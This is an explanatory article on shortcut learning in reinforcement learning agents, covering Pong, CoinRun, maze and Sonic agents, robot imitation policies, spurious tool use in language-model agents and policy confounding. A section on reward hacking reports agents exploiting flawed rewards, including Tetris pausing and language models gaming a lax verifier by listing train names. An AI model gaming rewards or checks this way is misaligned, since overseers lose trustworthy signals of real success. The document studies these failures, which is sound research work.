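# Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning agents, and whether changes to the training schedule reduce it

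## What counts as a shortcut in an agent trained by reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does and adjusting it to collect more. The agent isn't told which actions are right or why, so it can learn a rule that earns the reward during training but relies on a cue that only happens to accompany success. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. A shortcut fails when the cue no longer accompanies success, and it can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened in the Atari game Pong.

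Pong is a video game version of table tennis. The agent moves one paddle up and down, and a short program inside the game moves the other. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the agent gets +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent misses it, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent's total reward for a game therefore lies between −21 and 21.

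During training, the policy, a neural network that chooses moves from the screen image, plays for a while as the software records every image, move and reward. A training algorithm then changes the policy so that moves that led to more reward than a value network predicted become more likely. The updated policy plays the next stretch, and the loop repeats. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran this loop with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm) on eight copies of the game at once. They used 2,048 steps from each copy per update and trained for 20 million frames. They measured the score every 500,000 frames and, at the end, kept the version that had scored best. A policy is deployed when someone fixes a version of it and puts it to use, whether for a final test, as in this study, or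 to serve users or gather more training data.

The resulting agents played well, averaging 20.9 points out of 21 on an older version of the Atari software. On the current version, which repeats the previous move at random a quarter of the time, they averaged 16.4, still above the human reference score of 14.6.

The opponent in Pong is a simple program that moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above, so the paddle's height closely follows the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player run for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle with almost no loss of accuracy.

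Delfosse and colleagues found that their Pong agents had learned to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle. The first sign came from an agent whose decisions pass through a readable decision tree, built on named quantities such as the distance between two objects. The tree chose moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. Agents trained on the normal game, both the readable ones and ordinary neural networks, fell to the level of random play. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent.

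Delfosse and colleagues tested whether hiding the opponent makes the game too hard. They removed the opponent from the list of objects that the readable agent receives. Agents of this type could play both the normal game and the one with the hidden opponent, so the screen shows what an agent needs even when the opponent is hidden.

Researchers suspected that agents were learning shortcuts before they had proof. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball with agents trained against one that tracked it only part of the time. The first group learned the better policy and often won with 21 points. The authors inferred that these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position, and judged them unsuitable for playing against people.

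### Why the score and the action hide it

Reward depends on what the agent does, not on why it does it. When the height of the opponent's paddle, *e*, stays close to the height of the ball, *b*, a policy that steers by *e* makes nearly the same moves as one that steers by *b*. The two policies therefore earn nearly the same reward, which gives the training algorithm almost no basis for selecting one over the other. Picking the best-scoring version at the end has the same problem. On the current Atari software, the readable agents that could see the opponent averaged 17.2 points and those that could not averaged 17.5, a difference well within the spread between runs.

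Watching single moves does not reveal a shortcut either. Dillies and colleagues show one position in which a PPO agent with the maximum score picks the correct move, but moves down and misses the ball when the opponent is erased from the same image.

Importance maps, which colour the parts of the image that influenced a decision, do not reveal shortcuts because they leave out how the network combines those parts. For Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, just as one would hope to see from an agent that understood the game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts across many Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, and describe them as choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

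### The definition

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from work on neural networks in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under "more challenging testing conditions", such as real use. The paper distinguishes shortcuts from rules that solve only the training data, because a shortcut also solves fresh data drawn from the same source. A shortcut fails when the data change in a systematic way, while the intended solution still works.

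Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

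In Pong, "fresh data of the same kind" means more games against the same opponent, and an agent that follows the opponent's paddle keeps passing that test. The definition also depends on what people intended the agent to do. Following the paddle works well enough if the agent will only ever face this opponent with its paddle in view, but it counts as a shortcut because people wanted an agent that returns the ball.

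In language-model agents, the shortcut can be in an intermediate step, such as a tool call. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with access to web search and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag imitating the label of a web index. They then added the tag to school maths problems from a separate test set. The search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% on the same problems without it. Accuracy was similar (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so grading only the answers would have missed the extra searches. Accuracy differed more with another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer. On the same test set, it was 81.6% with that cue and 93.4% without.

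Under Yang and colleagues' definition, an agent can take a shortcut and still answer correctly. A policy π has a spurious association between a cue *a* and a tool *T* when two conditions hold. Adding the cue to a question *x* makes the policy much more likely to call the tool, so π(*T* | *x*, *a*) ≫ π(*T* | *x*), and calling the tool gives no better chance of reward than not calling it. This definition is looser than that of Geirhos and colleagues, but the two agree if grading covers the tool call as well as the answer.

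### Overfitting, goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking

Three other failures get mixed up with shortcuts, partly because the literature uses the words loosely.

Overfitting means doing better on the training tasks than on new tasks of the same kind. An agent that has memorised the button presses for a fixed set of mazes overfits, because it fails on new mazes from the same generator. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is the average reward on training levels minus the average reward on unseen levels. A level is one instance of a task, such as one maze. The Pong agents do not have this problem, since they consistently beat the usual opponent. Yet *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), a study of another training algorithm on Pong, describes agents as overfitting to the opponent's weaknesses. The wording makes sense if the opponent is treated as a training set of size one. By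 the definitions here, exploiting those weaknesses is a shortcut, and more games against the same opponent would not reveal it.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

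Competence distinguishes a shortcut from incapacity. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is incapacity. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties.

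A shortcut seems better described as a faulty rule, which can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal, as in CoinRun, or to fail altogether, as in Pong with a hidden opponent. *HackAtari* (2024), which presents a set of modified Atari games for tests like these, equates shortcut learning in reinforcement learning with goal misgeneralisation, and Delfosse and colleagues describe misaligned goals in Pong. But a Pong agent that plays at random level once the opponent disappears is not competently pursuing any goal.

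Reward hacking has a different origin, a flaw in the reward itself. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Delfosse and colleagues describe how agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more points in total. This failure occurs during training, without any change to the environment, and the agent still scores highly.

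Reward hacking still overlaps with shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues count it as an example and cite a program that paused Tetris so that it would never lose. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward shortcut" in a study where language models had to find a rule explaining why some trains go east and others west. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and an automatic checker accepted the list because it tested only whether each train was labeled correctly. Renaming the trains exposed the shortcut, much as hiding the opponent exposes one in Pong.

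Helff and colleagues prevented the shortcut by changing the reward. They trained two otherwise identical models, one with a lax checker and one with a strict checker. With the lax checker, a growing gap opened between the reward the model earned and the reward a strict checker would have given. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This matters for attempts to reduce shortcuts through the training schedule, because if the reward favours the wrong behaviour, a schedule that makes learning more effective may well produce more of it.

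### What "training schedule" can mean

The phrase covers at least five separate decisions, and evidence about one of them is not evidence about the others.

1. Which tasks the agent trains on, and in what order. A person can decide this, or an automatic rule, which researchers call a curriculum. Placing the coin at random in some CoinRun levels is a change of this kind, and so is varying the opponent in Pong.
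2. How often each part of the network changes. The policy and the value network need not move at the same pace; an algorithm could update one of them many times for each update of the other.
3. Whether a new network takes over during training. The newcomer can first learn to imitate the old network's outputs, a procedure known as distillation, or the engineers can reset some layers to random values and let them learn again.
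4. Whether acting and learning run separately. In the loop above, the freshly updated policy gathers the next batch of data. In other systems a fixed copy plays while a separate process learns. IMPALA, an algorithm that spreads data collection over many machines, works roughly in this way. Blüml and colleagues found that it held up better than its rivals on altered Atari games and named distributed data collection as one likely reason among several, but they did not test that reason on its own.
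5. How often someone retrains an agent that is already deployed. At one extreme the answer is never. At the other, learning does not stop at all, as in a small simulated world of Shah and colleagues where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent kept learning throughout and in most runs still felled every tree, then went through a long spell of almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing.

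Most studies of changes to the training schedule report the score on unseen tasks, but a higher score does not prove that a shortcut is gone. Suppose a CoinRun agent is trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. It dies before reaching the coin in 30% of unseen levels, and a new schedule cuts this to 10%. At 10 points per coin, its average reward rises from 7 to 9, and the generalisation gap may shrink too. But if the unseen levels come from the same generator, their coins are also at the right-hand end, and the agent may still just be running to the right and dying less often.

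## Why does an agent learn a superficial cue when a general strategy would earn as much?

An agent that runs to the end of every CoinRun level earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin, as long as the coin is at the end. Training can favor one strategy over the other only on levels where they earn different rewards, and the original game, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has hardly any such levels. Equal reward explains how an agent can keep relying on a superficial cue throughout training, but not why agents so often learn the cue instead of the general strategy.

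### Rules that earn the same reward

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels. The agents learned to handle many layouts, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was at the end of every level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the difference could come simply from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

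A few training levels where the cue fails can be enough to push an agent toward the general strategy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

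The shortcut was harder to remove in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an unreliable guide. This may be because the agent loses very little reward by going to the corner first when the cheese is nearby.

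In another of their games, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels with 3 keys and 10 chests "non-distinguishing", since an agent that valued keys for their own sake would still open chests. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing, because such an agent would make long detours. A later section covers curricula that aim to give the agent more distinguishing levels.

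When two strategies earn the same reward, different parts of one agent can even learn different ones. Langosco and colleagues tested what the value network in their CoinRun agent had learned by comparing its predictions on 950 images. It predicted high reward near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The value network's predictions peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent right and through the wall in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the value network associated with reward.

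### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up by training over 1,000 agents and testing them on over 10 million episodes. They first found a weakness in the original test, which often gave the agent no red line to choose. The software shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, and this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time.

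The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects, a yellow gem and a red line, were always visible, and the first agent they trained still preferred the gem. They then trained 100 agents in the same way except for the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the researchers swapped the red line for a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

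The explanation seems to lie in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is strong in red and green and absent from blue, so an agent can find a yellow line on every training level by using either the red grid or the green grid. On a black background, an agent that relies on red cannot detect a green line, so it heads for the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that preferred the green line had learned to rely on green.

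The researchers tested this with 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line, which is decent support but leaves much of the variation unexplained. In another experiment, agents trained on a red line against black could use only the red grid. The researchers expected these agents to behave alike, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers do not know why.

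The random seed also produced rare behaviour. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a single agent therefore gives little evidence of how another agent trained the same way would behave.

### Details that identify the level

CoinRun's cue was the same in every level. An agent can also pick up details that work only in the levels it has practised. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the agent earns reward for moving forward through a level. They trained on 47 levels and tested on 11 others. Importance maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and other background objects. These change as the agent advances, so they are correlated with its progress. (Part of that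 correlation comes from the agent repeating the same run, a problem called policy confounding that the next section takes up.)

The maps alone would be weak evidence, but Song and colleagues also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached a training reward of 5,000, the same as an agent that saw the full screen. When they blacked out the scoreboard during normal training, average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are modest, so the scoreboard was probably only a small part of what the agents had overfitted to.

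Song and colleagues describe what the agent receives as

φ_θ(*s*) = *h*(*f*(*s*), *g*_θ(*s*)),

where *s* is the true state of the game and θ identifies the level. The function *f* produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and the enemies. The function *g*_θ produces features that depend on the level, such as the background, and *h* combines the two into one observation.

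A simple control problem shows how an agent can rely on a superficial cue without losing reward in training. Suppose the best action is a fixed linear function of the state, and the observation encodes the state twice, once in a way that never changes and once in a way that changes from level to level. With only one training level, the agent can take a share α of its action from the first encoding and the rest from the second. Every value of α gives the same action and the same reward, but only α = 1 carries over to a new level. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training cannot remove the part that depends on the level. They also found that the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

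More levels make memorising harder, though how much harder depends on the network. In a version of the task that showed agents only the level-specific features, a small image network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The network design published with IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version could not memorise even 2.

By the definitions used here, the Sonic agents overfitted, but partly by relying on a superficial cue, so the case looks much like a shortcut. Unlike the CoinRun shortcut, this overfitting shows up on ordinary unseen levels.

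### When few levels make a visible task partly hidden

A limited set of levels can also make the more reliable strategy earn less in training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so map-reading earns more than peeking and training favours it. In new zoos, the robot misreads some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, peeking would have worked better.

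The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing about the task is hidden in principle. But a robot that has seen only a few maps cannot be sure how to read a new one, so the otters' location is partly hidden from it.

Ghosh and colleagues make this precise by treating the agent's uncertainty as part of the task. Let *D* be everything the agent experienced in training, and let *P*(*M* | *D*) be the probability, given *D*, that the environment works as model *M* describes. Each test episode then amounts to drawing one *M* from this distribution and acting in it without knowing which was drawn. They call this an epistemic POMDP (a partially observed Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task with hidden information). If the assumptions behind *P* are right, a policy's expected reward at test time equals its expected reward in the epistemic POMDP. The best policy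 may take actions that are not the best in any single *M*. Peeking is one such action, because in any given zoo a robot that could read the map would do better to follow it.

The problem appeared in an experiment with a guessing game. The agent guesses what piece of clothing a picture shows, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. Agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns how much reward each action will bring, always gave the same answer to the same picture. When that answer was wrong, they repeated it until the episode ended. Agents that changed their answer after a mistake did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

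The loss can be large. As a made-up example, suppose the agent's training leaves two plausible labels for a picture, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an episode allows 20 guesses, with one point lost for each wrong guess. An agent that always repeats the likelier label loses 20 points in one case out of ten, or 2 points on average. An agent that tries the other label after a mistake loses 0.1 points on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy for an agent that cannot remember earlier guesses is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 90% and 10%. The agent then guesses the two labels 75% and 25% of the time and loses about 0.6 points on average.

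The effect also appears in larger games. Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO agents on 50 levels of the maze game in Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels that includes CoinRun. Reward on unseen mazes fell during training, and the final policy did worse than the random one it started from. To address this, they trained four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalised them for disagreeing. With 200 training levels, this method beat PPO on three of four games and matched it on the fourth.

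This argument explains why agents learn brittle strategies, but it does not show that they rely on superficial cues. The robot is right to use the zoo map but hasn't learned to read it well enough, and it would learn to with enough training zoos. In CoinRun, by contrast, heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level would still earn the same reward if the agent trained on more levels with the coin at the end.

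### Data collected in separate batches

Whether variety in the training data helps depends on how it is arranged. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this in robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. These robots do not learn from reward, so the study shows the effect of the data alone.

Many robot policies train on Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million robot episodes from separate datasets. Each dataset tends to have its own rooms, camera positions and tasks. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another dataset. They concluded that the policies relied on visual cues that indicated the dataset and ignored the instruction.

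They measure how strongly an irrelevant factor *v*, such as the camera position, is tied to a relevant factor *u*, such as the object to pick up. For two equally large datasets that share no values of either factor, the normalised mutual information between *u* and *v* is

4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety of *u* and *v* inside each dataset, measured in bits. A value of 1 means that each factor fully determines the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If each dataset has one camera position and one object, *C* is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common objects, combined independently, *C* is 8 and the result falls to 1/3. Overlap between the datasets can lower it further.

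An experiment with a real robot arm fits this account. Xing and colleagues took an existing policy and trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position, object and instruction. When they swapped the camera positions, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task paired with that camera position in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. The wrong-task behaviour disappeared and success rose to 75%. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera position also helped, raising success to 55%.

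Adding more camera positions made shortcut learning worse when each task had its own position. In a simulation, increasing the number of positions from 2 to 10 in this way reduced success with unfamiliar combinations to zero, because every new position was another cue to the task. The real-world experiments were small, and people scored how far each policy relied on the shortcut, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

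### Networks favour features that are easy to learn

The colour-grid result suggests that chance decides between equally useful cues. Work on image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, finds that some cues are more likely to be learned than others. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues were equally valid and found that they tended to adopt the cues in a regular order, with colour ahead of orientation, for example. According to the paper, many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

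A network can even favor a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the right answer more often. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease of extraction "availability" and distinguish it from how well a feature predicts the answer. They built artificial datasets with two features, a core feature and a shortcut. In one set of experiments, the core feature predicted the correct class 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong.

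Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable here because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted only the excess reliance as shortcut bias. The networks relied on the shortcut too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced the bias. In a test with images where the colours of a circle and a square each gave a clue to the class, a standard image network favoured the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable clue.

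These experiments used classifiers rather than agents trained by reward, so applying their results to Pong, where the opponent's paddle is bigger than the ball, would be a guess. Langosco and colleagues do expect agents to favour cues that are simpler and cues that give more frequent feedback. They suggest that more frequent feedback is one reason their agent learned to collect keys, but they did not test this separately.

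It is also hard to define what counts as a simple feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

The effect of network size is unclear too. Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper networks, whereas Song and colleagues found that extra layers often reduced the generalisation gap in control tasks. These findings may be compatible, because the irrelevant features in Song's tasks changed from level to level, while Hermann's shortcut remained useful throughout the training data. Still, we shouldn't expect that making a network larger or smaller will prevent shortcut learning in general.

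More data can favor a complex rule over a simple one if the complex rule needs less correction. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which includes the rule and the corrections for its mistakes. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 bits per example. The simple rule gives the shorter description up to 2,250 examples, and the complex rule gives the shorter one after that.

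On this view, more data favours the complex rule only if the simple one makes mistakes. The rule "run right" makes none in standard CoinRun, which would explain why training on 100,000 levels did not eliminate it. Kasetty and colleagues also warn that more data can lead a network to learn complex cues that are themselves unreliable, in which case limiting the data can help.

### Reward that looks only at the final answer

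In CoinRun, an agent that relies on the shortcut loses its reward as soon as the coin moves. Other shortcuts, such as the unnecessary web searches that Yang and colleagues studied, can reduce reward only slightly or not at all, even when conditions change.

Their training reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent searches with probability *q*, and its chance of a correct answer is *r*₁ with a search and *r*₀ without one. Its expected reward is then

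*q r*₁ + (1 − *q*) *r*₀,

which changes with *q* only if *r*₁ and *r*₀ differ. On a maths problem where the agent can simply ignore the search results, they may be nearly equal, and the reward gives it little reason to stop searching. On the factual questions, searching helps. If a cue appears only on factual questions, every training example with the cue is one where searching tends to pay.

Yang and colleagues tried six cues, each in a separate training run, on their 1,000 training questions. Three suggested searching: the web index tag, a tag reading "reference", and the answer-format instruction. The other three, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested programming. In the main experiments, the search cues appeared on all the factual questions and the programming cues on all the maths problems.

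Each cue's effect is the rate of tool use with the cue minus the rate on the same questions without it. The table shows the effects for searches on maths problems, in percentage points. The last column shows the results with a remedy described below.

| Cue in training | Extra searches, advanced maths | Extra searches, school maths | Same two tests with a penalty for needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
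| Web index tag | 19.9 | 39.2 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| "Reference" tag | 7.7 | 20.1 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Answer-format instruction | 21.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 and 0.3 |

Agents trained without any cue showed a difference of at most 1.8 points in these tests, so the cues had little effect on their own.

The programming cues had no comparable effect. They changed the use of Python on factual questions by between −0.3 and 5.2 points, and agents trained without cues showed differences of up to 5.3 points. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the agent had learned to use search well but not Python, so there was no successful habit for a programming cue to trigger. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between about 45% and 50%.

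The programming cues might also have failed because they were poor cues, so Yang and colleagues swapped them with the search cues. Search cues on the maths problems still did not meaningfully increase Python use. Programming cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn, raised searches on maths by at most 3.5 points. A strong shortcut therefore appeared only when the agent had learned to use the tool and the cue's wording suggested that tool.

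The competence explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing search, which the agent learned to use, with Python, which it didn't. The two tools differ in other ways as well. A stronger test would be to train the agent until it was also good at Python and see whether the programming cues began to work.

Yang and colleagues also varied how closely the answer-format cue was tied to factual questions. When 80% of the questions with the cue were factual, the cue still added 11.7 points to searches on advanced maths. At 70%, the effect vanished. The shortcut therefore persisted with counterexamples in one cued question in five, whereas in CoinRun, counterexamples in 2% of levels made a large difference. The systems are too different to compare directly, but part of the gap may arise because a language model that searches needlessly can still earn full reward, while a CoinRun agent that runs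 past the coin earns none.

Penalising unnecessary tool calls removed nearly all of the cue's effect, as the table shows. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary to answer the question, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. Accuracy on maths did not fall, and on the school problems with the web index tag it rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

The penalty results cover only maths problems, where the ideal number of searches is close to zero. An agent that had stopped searching would score just as well on this measure, so the results don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it. The method also depends on the judge model, which the authors acknowledge may be biased, and the same model graded the final answers. All the experiments used artificial cues and one model with 7 billion parameters. Each run used a single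 random seed, which is a real weakness given how much the seed alone changed the maze agents.

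## How does an agent's own behaviour create misleading cues?

People built the misleading cue in CoinRun into its levels, but an agent can also create one through its own behaviour, as happened in part with the timer in Sonic. An agent that always behaves the same way sees only a small part of its environment. Within that part, observations that are otherwise unrelated to reward can correlate with it because of the agent's policy, and the agent can come to rely on that correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

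### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal, but only at the start. It then walks to the right, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives -1, and every step gives -0.1. The agent sees its location throughout and can remember past observations, including the signal.

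Early in training, the agent wanders, so its location is a poor guide to which signal it saw. Later it finds a shortest route to each goal and settles on the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. From then on, an agent on the upper route must have seen green, so it can forget the signal and walk to the goal at the end of its route. This works only if the two routes don't overlap. Several routes are equally short, so an agent could also walk along the top after both signals, in which case it would still need to remember the signal at the end.

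A made-up calculation shows how the cue develops. Suppose the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the matching route with probability *p*. If it forgets the signal and goes to the goal at the end of its route, it earns +1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, or 2*p* − 1 on average. If we ignore step penalties, an agent that remembers the signal can always earn 1. Forgetting therefore lowers the average reward by 1 when *p* is 0.5, by 0.2 when *p* is 0.9, and by 0 when *p* is 1.

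Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in this maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower routes. If an agent sees green, slips to the lower route and then goes by location alone, it ends up at the purple goal. The agents' reward fell sharply, although they could have reached every position in the icy maze in the original one too. The researchers call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

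To check whether the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers also took the observations an agent had in memory, switched the signal from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect in the top right corner of the maze, near the goal, which showed that the agents had learned to use the signal there. That effect was weaker by 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, so the agents had unlearned this use of the signal. Meanwhile, the effect at the starting position grew.

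### Enough information everywhere, or only on the usual route

The formal definition rests on how much information an agent needs. Let *s* be everything the agent has observed and done so far in a run, and let Φ(*s*) be the part that it uses. Suau and colleagues call Φ a Markov state representation if it predicts rewards and future states as well as the full history does, in every state and for every action. For rewards, this means that

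*R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(Φ(*s*), *a*) for all *s* and *a*.

In the T-Maze, the smallest representation that meets this condition consists of the initial signal and the current location.

A π-Markov representation has to meet the same conditions only in the states the policy π visits and for the actions it takes there. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, its location alone is enough from the first step onwards. Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov representation is confounded by the policy when it uses only some of the variables in a smallest Markov representation.

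Their definition of "confounded" compares observing something with setting it. For some state and action,

*R*^π(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ *R*^π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*),

or the same kind of inequality holds for the next state. The left side is the reward when an agent following π arrives in a state with these values by itself. The "do" on the right side is notation from causal inference. It means that someone sets the variables to these values and then considers every state that shares them, including states the policy never visits.

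For the trained agent, being at the green goal perfectly predicts a reward of +1, but only because the agent chooses to go there after a green signal and never after a purple one. If someone places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 after green and −1 after purple, which averages 0 when the signals are equally common.

Policy confounding can also lead an agent to use information that has nothing to do with the task. Suau and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent sees its location and a clock. If the agent always takes the same route from the same starting cell, it can work out its location from the clock and choose every move by the time alone. They use this to explain agents' use of the timer in Sonic, and also apply it to older Atari experiments in which a game ran identically every time and an agent could score highly by memorising a sequence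 of moves.

### Old experience and random actions

The researchers compared PPO with DQN in the T-Maze and two other grid worlds, averaging results over 10 random seeds. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from data its current policy has just produced. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, which stores past experience, including data from earlier policies.

In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it gets close to the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. Diversion is a maze with two rows. The best route in training stays in the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore which row it is in. The test version blocks that route and forces the agent into the bottom row. The agent can see everything it needs in Diversion, so the problem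 does not depend on hidden information.

In all three worlds, PPO's reward in the altered version rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN performed optimally in both versions long after learning the best route.

These two algorithms differ in many ways, so a second experiment that changed only the size of DQN's replay buffer is more informative. DQN coped with the ice when the buffer held 100,000 experiences, but its reward in the icy maze fell when the buffer held only 10,000. Results were similar in the other two worlds. The buffer discards its oldest experiences first. DQN began with random actions and stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer contained nothing from the exploration phase. The large buffer discarded nothing until step 100,000.

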